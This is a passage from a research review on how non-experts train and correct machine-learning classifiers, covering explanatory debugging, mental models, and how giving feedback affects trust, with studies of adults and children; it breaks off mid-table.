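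Small tests are also easy to pass. A model that is 80% accurate will get five random inputs right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To be reasonably sure that fewer than 5% of a model's answers are wrong, a person would have to check 59 random inputs without finding an error, because a model with a 5% error rate has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing that test (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Few people will check that many. The results also apply only to the version tested. Groce and colleagues treat a retrained classifier as a new program and assume nothing about it from the old tests, since a repair in one place can cause errors elsewhere.

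How much of this checking is worthwhile depends on what happens when the model is wrong. Yang and colleagues interviewed a developer who had trained a model to recognise sounds in his home, such as the ding of a microwave, and send an alert. It worked well only in his home, which was enough for him. He could reasonably stop without estimating the error rate, because he had tested the model where he would use it, errors did little harm, and he was likely to notice them.

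The same researchers mention a corporate recruiter who built a classifier of job candidates' profiles to help him make decisions. If the model rates a good candidate poorly and he relies on that rating, the candidate is harmed and he never finds out. He would learn little from months of use without a visible mistake. He would have to interview some of the people the model had rated poorly to learn whether it was good enough.

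## What do people believe the model is doing, and do explanations help?

How people try to fix a model depends on why they think it went wrong. The crowdworker who blamed the black stove wanted to change the background, while someone who thought the phone had misread the label would have moved the camera closer. Such beliefs make up a person's mental model, which they use to predict what the system will do. If more accurate beliefs lead to better fixes, software could help people by explaining its predictions.

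### Measuring a mental model

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they ask questions and score the answers. They may ask people to predict what the system will do with a new input. These predictions are easy to score, but people can be right without understanding the system, since anyone would guess that a message containing the word "hockey" belongs in the hockey folder. Multiple-choice questions about how the system works partly avoid this problem, though people can still guess.

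Researchers can also ask people to explain the model in their own words, then grade the explanations. These may reveal misconceptions that nobody thought to list. For example, in *LUCY-learn*, pupils explained image classifiers in writing before and after a lesson, and Millar and Blackwell (2025) sorted the explanations into four levels.

Beliefs about a model can be useful for training it without being correct, and vice versa. Many of the crowdworkers wrongly believed that the phone could read labels, but this led them to take useful photos. Conversely, someone may know exactly how a spam filter combines its evidence and still not know which word to change. Tests of mental models mostly measure correctness, so experiments should separately measure whether people train the system better.

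### What people wanted to tell an email classifier

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009; early results published in 2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues studied how people would correct a classifier if no interface restricted them. Thirteen students without a computer science background checked messages that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders. Each message came on paper with a predicted folder and an explanation. Participants thought aloud and could write on the sheets or move them around.

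Everyone saw three styles of explanation. One showed the rule used to choose the folder, such as one based on the sender's name. Another listed the words in the message that counted most for and against the folder. The third showed the earlier message that had most influenced the prediction.

| | Rule | Keywords | Similar message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked it the easiest to understand | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
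| Predicted the folder of a new message | Nearly all | Nearly all | 4 of 13 |
| Gave roughly the right reason for a prediction | A majority | Nearly all | 3 of 13 |

The words that counted against a folder caused confusion, and nobody had anything good to say about them.

Participants made 331 criticisms and suggestions. Just over half (53%) concerned which words the classifier should use, and another 12% concerned how much a word should count. Some asked for things a plain word counter cannot do, such as using combinations of words. Two thirds of the suggestions drew on common sense or a knowledge of English, which a classifier can hardly learn from 122 messages. Participants also made mistakes. They disagreed with the predicted folder 28% of the time (22% correctly and 6% wrongly, judged by the owner's original filing).

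Stumpf and colleagues then changed their algorithms to use some of these suggestions, tested the new versions on stored data, and concluded that the approach was feasible. However, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) cites the same article as a warning that users' feedback may make predictions worse.

In *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) let people correct a working classifier. Users could ask why a message had gone into one folder instead of another, see a bar chart of the words responsible, and adjust the bars. Amershi and colleagues report that most participants significantly improved their classifiers, but all ran into difficulties. They had trouble choosing among thousands of words and did not understand why changing one word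 altered the predictions for seemingly unrelated messages.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

In Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues' *Tell Me More?* (2012), a researcher explained the system to people in person. The 62 participants, only one of whom was familiar with computer science, used an internet radio station that played artists similar to one they had named. They could rate songs, ask for something more energetic, or tell the station to prefer or avoid music with descriptions such as "garage rock". Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty people spent another 15 minutes learning how the recommender worked, including how it used descriptions of artists' music to find similar artists. Everyone then used the station for five days.

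Six multiple-choice questions, asked before and after the five days, described a goal and asked which action would best achieve it. The score was

score = Σ (correctness × confidence)

where correctness is 1 or −1 and confidence runs from 1 to 4, depending on how many answers the person could rule out. Scores could therefore range from −24 to +24, and a confident mistake cost more than a hesitant one.

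The people who had the extra lesson scored higher both times (p = .004 and p < .001), and neither group's average changed significantly in between. Five days of use therefore did not teach people how the recommender worked, but it did make those without the extra lesson more confident. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the 5.3 among those who had the lesson.

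It is less clear that the lesson gave people useful beliefs. Music recommendations have no correct answers, so the researchers asked people how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. The lesson made no significant difference to satisfaction, and people with higher final scores were not significantly more satisfied. People whose scores had improved most were more likely to say the effort was worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. Amershi and colleagues also report that people who learned more were more satisfied, although that result narrowly missed significance (p = .053).

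The extra lesson may have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson and 16 of the 32 who did not. Kulesza and colleagues found that 22 out of 30 differed significantly from an even split (p = .011), but comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about .06.

### How complete and how accurate should an explanation be?

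A researcher cannot be there to explain every piece of software, so *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) used written explanations. It distinguished between soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. Describing a music recommender as using only loudness, when it also uses tempo and energy, is unsound. Showing only five of the 15 listeners whose tastes influenced a recommendation is incomplete.

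Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The soundest explanations showed some of these trees, and the least sound replaced them with a rule about one feature. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and scaled the result from 0 to 10.

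| Soundness | Completeness | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-highest average |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | 4 | Some of the worst scores |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, although very unsound explanations lost people's trust. Each group had four or five people, so a few unusually attentive participants could have produced this pattern. The researchers treated the study as qualitative and did not test the differences statistically.

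All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs. They also talked much more about features than about how the system combined them. The best score was 8.4. People with higher scores were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with their recommendations.

### Correcting one word

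*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed that explanations should pass in both directions between the software and the user. The software shows the reasons for a prediction, and the user corrects those reasons as well as the label.

The method is easiest to follow in a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words. Suppose it sorts messages about hockey and baseball, and the two folders contain equal numbers of messages and words. For each word w it calculates a ratio:

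r(w) = (1 + occurrences in hockey messages) / (1 + occurrences in baseball messages)

The added 1 is an imaginary occurrence, which prevents a word that is missing from one folder from ruling that folder out completely. Multiplying the ratios of the words in a message gives the odds that it is about hockey. Here are three words the classifier has learned:

| Word | In hockey messages | In baseball messages | r(w) |
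|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| pitcher | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| season | 1 | 4 | 2/5 |

A new message reads "Our goal is a new pitcher", and the classifier ignores the words outside its vocabulary. The odds of hockey are 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the software predicts hockey with a probability of 67% and shows the user that "goal" was the main reason. The user knows that "goal" can mean any kind of aim and lowers its weight. To do this, the software adds two imaginary occurrences of "goal" to the baseball folder, which reduces the word's ratio to 6/3 = 2. (The example ignores the slight change to the folder's total.) The odds are now 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so the probability of hockey falls to 40% and the message moves to the baseball folder.

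Another message, "The best goal of the season", was correctly in the hockey folder. Its odds of being about hockey were 6 × 2/5 = 2.4, or a probability of 71%. The edit lowered them to 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, or 44%, so this message also moved to baseball. The user saw the reason for one prediction, but the weight of "goal" affects every message that contains the word.

Giving "pitcher" more weight would have been a safer correction. Five more imaginary occurrences of the word in the baseball folder would make its ratio 1/8 and the odds for the first message 6/8, which is enough to move that message to baseball. The message about the best goal of the season would have stayed where it was. A user who looks at only one message cannot tell which edit is safer.

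### Does explanatory debugging work?

The 2015 experiment tested this method with a program called EluciDebug, which looks like an ordinary email program. For each message, it shows the words behind the prediction, with stronger evidence in larger letters. A separate chart has a bar for every word the classifier uses. The user can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. Messages whose predicted folder has just changed turn grey, so the user has a chance to notice a side effect like the one above, and an undo button reverses any edit.

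Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with at most an introductory programming course. Participants had 30 minutes to train the most accurate classifier they could for telling hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version in which they could only label messages. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants 12 short messages on other topics, asked whether the classifier would choose hockey or baseball and why, and scored only the reasons.

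| Average | With explanations and word edits | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F-score in the program | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F-score when using every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Which group trained the better classifier depends on how many words the classifier uses. The labels-only version used just the ten words it found most informative. People with EluciDebug started with ten words, removed most of them and added about 34 of their own. When the researchers ignored these edits and retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the labels-only group, which had four times as many labels, did better. Ordinary text classifiers often use all or most words, so someone with plenty of messages and half an hour may do better just to label them. Editing words is more useful when examples are scarce, because each action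 by people with EluciDebug improved the program's classifier about twice as much as each action by the labels-only group.

Four of the 5.4 points between the groups' understanding scores came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic. Only the EluciDebug group could see a chart of the important words during the test, so the result shows that people can read and apply such a chart, but not that they had formed beliefs they could use without it. Both groups did badly on questions about folder size, which also affects the prediction. Even with a bar graph of folder sizes in the program, the EluciDebug group averaged only 1.8 points out of 8.

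People who understood the classifier better also tended to have more accurate classifiers (a correlation of 0.28). But this correlation combines both groups, and EluciDebug could have raised understanding and accuracy separately, so it is weak evidence that better understanding improved accuracy.

### Corrections that help locally and harm overall

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied people choosing the features of a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and supplemented the experiments with simulations. On average, the users' changes did not improve the model, and they sometimes made it generalise worse because of overfitting.

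People can cause overfitting by confirming a coincidence. Suppose "Tuesday" happens to occur twice in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones, which gives it a ratio of 3. A user who sees it in the list might think of a team that plays on Tuesdays and increase the word's weight. The classifier then counts the same two occurrences twice, once through the data and once through the user. But a user who adds the word "puck" before it has appeared in any message gives the classifier new information.

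People may also remove useful evidence because it looks wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) give the example of the word "problems", which predicts a positive product review, possibly because satisfied customers write that they had "no problems". Many users would delete such a word or reverse its weight, which would make the predictions worse.

This may be why edits helped in the hockey task but not in Wu and colleagues' task. Words such as "puck" and "pitcher" clearly indicate one sport, while words that reveal an opinion can be harder to recognise. The hockey classifier also started with only ten labelled messages, so people's general knowledge had more to add. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered. In either case, a user can check an edit on labelled messages not used for training or editing.

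### Which ideas do novices find hard?

In the 2025 study by Cinca and colleagues, 20 highly educated novices worked through a tutorial at home, built classifiers in the graphical program Weka, and then discussed their answers in an interview. The researchers marked each answer right, partly right or wrong, and averaged the marks of those who answered.

| Question | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Why is it useful to have a training set and a test set? | 100% |
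| Why is cross-validation better? | 76% |
| What does a table of correct and incorrect predictions show? | 68% |
| What happens as the nearest-neighbour classifier uses more neighbours? | 62% |
| How does the nearest-neighbour classifier work? | 47% |

Seven participants were unsure whether a nearest-neighbour classifier uses a fixed number of the closest examples, which is correct, or every example within a certain distance. Most participants found decision trees the easiest algorithm because the branching rules resembled how they would sort the tutorial's flowers themselves. Eight could not understand a random forest, which combines many such trees, and several said they had trouble imagining data with more than two or three dimensions. Similarly, the music listeners in the 2013 study could name features but rarely explained how 100 trees combined them.

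Misconceptions about machine learning in general could affect what people build. Most participants thought machine learning was meant for difficult problems, and only one pointed out that it suits repetitive work with large amounts of data. Some would have removed unusual examples that lowered the score, even though these may be valid inputs that the model will receive again. Thirteen participants found it hard to say what a model or an algorithm is.

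Yet 15 of the 20 could describe a sound way to build a classifier for a large set of bicycle trips, including how to choose features, keep test data separate and compare algorithms. They had useful beliefs about the procedure without fully understanding the algorithms. However, describing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. Seven people did not finish the tutorial, two of them because of technical problems, so the marks for later questions come mostly from the people who were coping best.

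### Do these results apply to neural networks?

In naive Bayes, the word "goal" has the same ratio in every message, so a bar on a chart can show it exactly. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it. "Good" may be evidence of a positive review on its own and of a negative one after "not", so the user has no single weight to lower. A network that classifies photos computes features that often have no name. Novices who taught a neural network to recognise sketches had trouble understanding this kind of behaviour. Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly because they could explain it accurately, and they left open whether their method would suit other models.

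*LIMEADE* (2020) describes one way around the problem. It builds on methods that explain a single prediction by listing the words or other readable features that influenced it, even if the model uses different features. The user corrects the list, and the software turns the correction into artificial training examples and retrains the model. The user can still say that "goal" should count for less, but because the edit works through new examples, its effect is no longer exact, and retraining may also change predictions the user has not seen.

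*CUVE* makes the input readable instead. The user designs a small picture for each row of a table, for example a large red circle for a card payment made far from the cardholder's home, and a neural network learns to classify the pictures. All 16 participants said that this helped them understand the data or find patterns in it, and six said it was easy to see why the model made a prediction. The study did not check whether those six were right about the reasons. A participant could think a prediction was based on a circle's colour when the network had used its size.

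The findings about people's beliefs probably apply more widely than those about editing. In studies where the system was not a simple word counter, people assumed that a recommender used information it didn't have, and grew more confident without understanding it better. The gains from editing words came from a model whose features were all words the user could read and change. Repeating the hockey and baseball task with a neural network and a tool such as *LIMEADE* would show how much of those gains remains.

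## Do people trust a model more after helping to train it?

The non-experts Yang and colleagues interviewed trusted their models more than their consultants did, and the consultants thought this was because the non-experts had helped to build them. That is plausible, because people who train a model have some control over it and may see it improve. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites research on teams which found that people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input, and less if the leader ignored it. It also cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it.

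But helping to train a model could also lower people's trust in it. Correcting a model takes more effort than agreeing with it, so people who correct it may remember its mistakes better than its successes.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) follow Lee and See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

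Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a model's answer. One measure is the reliance rate, the share of decisions in which a person agrees with the model. Suppose a model labels ten photos and gets two wrong. One person accepts the eight correct labels and rejects the two wrong ones. Another accepts six correct labels and both wrong ones. Both have a reliance rate of 80%, but only the first accepted the model's labels exactly when they were correct, so some researchers also count how often people accept wrong answers.

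Trust is warranted if it matches how well the model performs. It can be too high, as when someone stops checking a model that often fails, or too low. Honeycutt and colleagues mention train operators who switched off alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased. So if helping to train a model lowers people's trust in it, that may be good or bad, depending on how well the model performs.

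### Correcting a face detector

In their 2020 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 Mechanical Turk workers three rounds of 30 photos in which a program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had actually prepared the boxes by hand, leaving out some faces and putting boxes around some other objects. Nothing participants did affected later photos.

All participants said whether the boxes in each photo were right. About half of them also had to correct any mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the model would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated. They told the other group that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

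Within each group, the model's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Every participant therefore saw 18 mistakes in 90 photos, but the mistakes were spread differently across the rounds. After each round, participants estimated the model's accuracy. At the end they rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the system was reliable, that it did as well as a highly competent person, and that it was easy to follow. Each participant's trust score was the average of these ratings.

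People who corrected the boxes thought the model was less accurate and trusted it less than people who made no corrections (both p < .01). Having to make corrections accounted for 3.5% of the variation in the errors of people's accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust. The difference in trust was about 0.45 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who made no corrections would trust the model more than a randomly chosen person who did about 63% of the time.

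The effect of making corrections on trust did not depend significantly on whether the model's accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people who made corrections to trust the model more if it improved and less if it did not. Participants did notice the changes in accuracy, and those who saw it rise were more confident that the system had used their corrections properly than those who saw no change (by 0.73 standard deviations). But with only about 25 people for each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of improvement.

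The change in accuracy also had no significant effect on trust overall. A model that ends at 90% accuracy deserves more trust in the next round than one that ends at 70%, so people's ratings did not clearly match how much trust the model deserved. However, they may have been rating the whole session, over which every version made the same number of mistakes.

The two groups saw equally accurate models, so the difference in trust can't have come from how well the models were trained. Everyone also had to judge every photo, so neither group simply overlooked the mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the extra work made mistakes more memorable, or that people found the work a nuisance.

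The word "reduces" in the paper's title refers to a difference between groups. The researchers measured trust only once, so they did not observe anyone losing trust. The group that made corrections differed from the other in two ways, because its members did extra work and believed the model was learning from it. They also had to give feedback. People who can correct a model whenever they like might feel more in control than people who must correct every mistake to get paid.

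### Extra work or the promise of learning?

The first experiment in the 2026 paper separated the effect of the extra work from the effect of believing that the model was learning. Honeycutt and colleagues used the same face detector at a constant 80% accuracy. Some participants only judged the boxes, and others also corrected them. In each group, only some believed that the model was learning from them. The analysis covered 107 people, including the matching groups from 2020.

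Believing that the model was learning made no significant difference to any measure. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the model had got worse (p < .05), but this effect accounted for only 3.7% of the variation. Their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly from those of people who only judged the boxes, though the difference was close to significant.

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that making corrections lowered trust, but the trust ratings did not differ significantly. This doesn't refute the 2020 result, because an experiment with 107 people would miss the effect about one time in three even if it is as large as it appeared in 2020. The new result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one either, since the two share some data. The evidence that corrections lower trust in the face detector therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

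The paper's other two experiments used a naive Bayes classifier that sorted textbook passages into history or computer science. It was right 80% of the time and displayed the five words that contributed most to each answer. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the subject and rated how relevant the words were, and a third did the same and also chose better words. The researchers told both feedback groups that the model was learning, although it was not. Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, either among 144 Mechanical Turk workers or among 94 students from a university computing department, many of whom would probably not count as non-experts.

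Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results differed from those for the face detector because the text task was more subjective. It is clear whether a box contains a face, so correcting the detector means fixing an obvious mistake. People can disagree about which five words are most relevant, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the model to think as they do. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity on its own. Among other differences, only the text classifier displayed reasons for its answers.

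Participants also misjudged whether the models were improving. Neither model changed, but on average all three text groups thought the classifier became more accurate, even those who had no reason to think it was learning, and people in the new face experiment thought the detector got worse. The perceived improvement in the text classifier was much larger when everyone saw the passages in the same order than when the researchers varied the order (17% of the variation versus 4.5%). The particular order may have caused part of the perceived improvement, although the two experiments also had different participants.

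### Explanations with and without a chance to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, found that giving feedback could raise trust. Participants on Mechanical Turk imagined having to sort their boss's email into messages about hockey and baseball, and judged whether a naive Bayes classifier would help. Most said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person reviewed 20 messages with the classifier's predictions. Half saw explanations highlighting the three words that most influenced each prediction. Within each half, some people gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label, and some named three words the classifier should use.

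The researchers ran the experiment once with a weaker classifier and once with a stronger one.

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test messages | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Participants analysed | 178 | 180 |
| Mistakes among the 20 messages | 5 | 2 |
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Average frustration (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Effect of explanations on trust | Lower (p < .001) | No clear overall effect |
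| Effect of giving feedback on trust | Higher (p = .015) | No clear overall effect |

With the weaker classifier, explanations and feedback had opposite effects on trust. The published test statistics imply that explanations accounted for about 8% of the variation in ranked trust ratings and feedback for about 5%. The effects on frustration were larger, at about 10% and 8%. Of the people who saw explanations but could not give feedback, 73% agreed that the classifier would be frustrating to use, compared with 23% of those who suggested words without seeing explanations.

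The explanations showed that the weaker classifier often relied on poor evidence, so lower trust may have been the right reaction. With the stronger classifier, the effect of feedback on trust depended on whether people saw explanations (p = .004, about 6% of the variation). The only clear difference was that, among people who saw no explanations, those who had to suggest words trusted the classifier less than those who gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give such detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it.

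The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the result for the weaker classifier seems to contradict the 2020 face experiment. In the face experiment, people were asked how reliable the system was. Smith-Renner and colleagues told people that the classifier would learn from their feedback after the 20 messages, then asked whether they would trust it with their boss's email. People could distrust what they had just seen and still have confidence in the next version. When Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether the weaker classifier could distinguish hockey from baseball, people who had suggested words rated it lower than people who had given no feedback (p < .05), even though they trusted it more. Giving feedback may therefore make people notice a model's current faults and also expect it to improve.

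The researchers later applied each person's feedback to see whether the classifiers improved as much as people had hoped. Labels raised the weaker classifier's accuracy to 83.6% on average, and word suggestions raised it to 86.2%. The stronger classifier gained at most 1.4 percentage points, yet people who suggested words for it expected more improvement than the other groups did.

Some people expected the model to improve even though they had taught it nothing. Of the 60 who gave the weaker classifier no feedback, 47% thought it would do better on the next set of messages, and 53% thought it would correctly label a message it had previously got wrong. Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. People can therefore have unwarranted trust in a model's future performance even when they have judged its present performance correctly.

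### Better-informed trust, worse agreement

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people who label examples recognise when a model has become good. An active learning algorithm chose the examples. Thirty-six Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI, judged from census records whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Their answers trained a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted evidence from each feature.

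There were three groups of 12 people. One group saw only the record, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Everyone answered 20 questions from a model at an early stage of training and 20 from one at a late stage, in random order. The early models started at 50% to 55% accuracy, and the late ones had already learned from 200 correct labels, which brought them to about 80%.

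After each stage, participants completed an eight-item questionnaire about how much they would trust the model in use. The increase in trust from the early model to the late one was 0.70 points larger on the five-point scale for people who saw explanations than for people who saw only the record (standard error 0.31, p = .03). Seeing predictions without explanations had no such effect. Explanations therefore made people's trust better justified, mainly because those who saw them had little trust in the early model.

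Ghai and colleagues found that, compared with predictions alone, explanations made people who knew more about the task label more accurately and people who knew less label less accurately (interaction 0.67, standard error 0.29, p = .03). They measured knowledge as the share of correct answers to 20 practice questions. Someone who scored ten percentage points higher in practice would gain about seven points more in labeling accuracy from the explanations.

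Among people with less knowledge, explanations also raised the share of agreements in which both person and model were wrong (p = .05). The researchers call this anchoring, because people's judgements stayed close to the model's answer. Suppose the model predicts a low income for a farmer and explains this with a long bar for "occupation". Someone who knows little about farmers' incomes may find this convincing, while someone who knows more can notice that the model has ignored the farmer's long working hours.

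Explanations made people's overall trust follow the model's quality more closely but also led some people to accept more wrong answers, so trust and reliance can change in different ways. Accepting a wrong answer matters even more during training than in ordinary use, because the answer then becomes a training label. The models in the three groups still ended up about equally accurate, perhaps because 20 labels were too few for such errors to have much effect.

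These findings need to be replicated, because each group had only 12 people and several results were close to the 5% significance threshold. One finding is that people with no knowledge of AI trusted the model highly when they saw no predictions, but the whole study included only 11 such people, or about four per group. The study also had no group that watched without labelling, so it can't show whether training a model raises trust.

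### An agent that does as it is told

Frustration and perceived intelligence show how people react when a model uses or ignores their input, though neither is the same as trust. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) describes two experiments on these reactions. In the first, 24 people with little or no experience of machine learning each trained two agents to rescue an injured person in a video game without touching the radiation. One agent learned from spoken praise and criticism, and the other followed spoken advice such as "go right".

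In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) compares the second agent to a pushed object. The agent immediately moves in the advised direction, keeps going for a set number of steps, and then goes back to exploring on its own. That number is the desired time between pieces of advice multiplied by the agent's steps per second. If people should need to speak only every four seconds and the agent takes two steps a second, it follows each piece of advice for eight steps. It also stores the advice for every situation it passed through, until the person replaces that advice.

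Participants found the agent that took advice less frustrating and more intelligent. One said they felt "powerless to direct future actions" with the other agent. This fits the behaviour of Sophie's trainers, who tried to use rewards as guidance.

The difference could have come from the kind of input or from how quickly the agent obeyed. In the second experiment, another 24 people gave the same four commands (left, right, up and down) to four agents that used the same algorithm. One agent followed each command for five steps, and another followed it for one. A third followed commands only some of the time, and a fourth waited two seconds before obeying. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating. They found the delayed agent the most frustrating and rated it the least intelligent. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues extended this work to tasks in which part of the environment is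 hidden in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021). They summarized the earlier findings as showing that satisfaction was highly correlated with quick responses and with following advice.

These judgements were partly warranted because, according to Feigh and Krening, the five-step agent earned more reward in less time, and with less input, than the delayed agent or the one that sometimes ignored commands. People may have been responding to these better results as well as to how well the agent followed commands. In the face and text experiments, by contrast, people's input had no effect on anything they saw, so those experiments could not show what happens when a model responds immediately.

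### Do the interviews and the experiments conflict?

The non-experts Yang and colleagues studied differed from the experimental participants in at least three ways. They worked on their own tasks, could see their models improve, and chose what to change. Any of these differences might explain why they trusted their models while people who corrected the face detector trusted it less.

The evidence is most direct for visible improvement, which the 2020 face experiment varied. Seeing accuracy rise did not reliably offset the effect of making corrections. But the improvement followed a fixed schedule, so participants could not see a specific correction fix a mistake. Someone who adds photos of a jar by the stove and then sees the phone identify it there has much better evidence that the model is learning from those photos.

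The evidence on the effect of choice is indirect, because participants in the classifier studies had to give whatever kind of feedback their group required. Honeycutt and colleagues note that earlier studies with positive results mostly let people adjust a system to their own preferences. In one, people who could change the settings of an academic paper recommender found the same recommendations more relevant. This suggests that control helps, but preferring certain papers is different from giving correct labels. Voluntary feedback could also come mostly from people who already like the system.

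None of these experiments varied whether people were training a model for their own use. Sorting an imaginary boss's email or looking for faces in a stranger's photos gives people little reason to care about the result. People training a model for themselves could be more forgiving because they have invested effort in it, or more critical because they will suffer from its mistakes.

The interviews do not show that taking part raised anyone's trust. Yang and colleagues compared non-experts with consultants, who had helped with some of the models and knew far more about how models fail. The difference in trust could therefore come entirely from expertise. The two kinds of evidence need not conflict, but separating the three factors does not reconcile them, because only one factor has been tested directly.

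A better test would use a task that matters equally to two people, such as sorting the messages in an office's shared inbox. One colleague trains the model while the other watches the same versions develop without giving input. Some trainers have to correct every mistake, and others choose when to step in. Afterwards, both decide which of the model's answers to accept on new messages. Taking part has made the trainer rely on the model too much if they accept more wrong answers than the observer does, or too little if they reject more correct ones.

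## How do children and disabled people train their own models?

Most of the people in the studies so far could inspect their own examples. A blind person who photographs a tin of soup can't see whether the tin is in the picture, and a deaf person who records a doorbell may not hear the lorry that passed at the same moment. Yet these people often have the most to gain from training a model themselves. General image recognisers learn mainly from photos taken by sighted people, and general sound recognisers cover only a short list of sounds. (A prosthetic arm raises a similar problem, because muscle signals differ from one wearer to the next.)

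Children can usually see and hear their examples, but they have little experience of what makes a test fair.

### Children who swap models

In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) observed 14 children aged 7 to 13 in two sessions, with 12 adults helping. The children used Google's Teachable Machine, a website that learned three categories from a webcam and displayed its confidence in each. Like a nearest-neighbour classifier, it compared the features of each new picture with those of earlier ones. The children taught it to recognise origami shapes, then swapped models with a partner and presented them to the group.

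The children gave each category an average of 61 pictures, with a range of 10 to 1,058. Of the 63 classifiers they trained, 51 had balanced categories. The website displayed the number of pictures beside each category, which may have helped the children keep them balanced. When a model failed, children usually discarded a category's pictures and started again. Every child did this, and only four added pictures to an existing set. The adults Yang and colleagues studied mostly added data instead. Starting again takes longer, but it removes bad examples.

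The children varied the angle, distance, colour and background of their pictures, and many pictures included the child's own face. The face was a false cue, but it caused no trouble while the children tested their own models, because the same face appeared in those tests. When they swapped and a partner held up the same origami, a check the children had not thought of themselves, the model often made mistakes.

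Finding a fault did not always lead to a good fix. John covered the camera with a coloured sticker so that no face or background could interfere. His model then worked for other people, but it recognised colours instead of origami. Kevin's model confused his blue coat with a blue paper ghost. He started again eight times, and after an adult pointed out the coat, he leaned out of the frame. His new pictures contained more background, which caused new errors that he blamed on the light. Three children waved their origami in front of the camera because they thought the model recognised movement. Their models worked in the children's own tests but failed in front of the group.

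As the sessions went on, children began to mention backgrounds, colours and hand size as causes of errors, often after an adult asked a question. Dwivedi and colleagues did not test the children's understanding before and after, so it is hard to say how far their ideas changed. Every child was also supposed to swap, so there was no comparison group. The children belonged to a design team that regularly evaluated new technology, and may have been better than most at explaining what they saw.

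### Supplying examples and testing them

In *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?*, Hitron, Orlev and colleagues (2019) tested more directly what children learn. They gave 30 children aged 10 to 13 a stick with a movement sensor. The software compared each new gesture with recorded ones and always assigned it to one of the available categories, so it could reject a wrong gesture only if someone had taught it a category for wrong gestures.

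One group of children recorded examples of gestures, tested the recogniser and then added more examples. Another only recorded examples and never saw how well they worked. The third only tested a recogniser that the researchers had trained. Before and after the activity, the children explained how a similar device could recognise a tennis stroke. The researchers counted how many children mentioned each of three ideas. The number before the activity is in brackets.

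| Idea in the child's explanation | Recorded and tested | Only recorded | Only tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs many examples | 7 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (2) |
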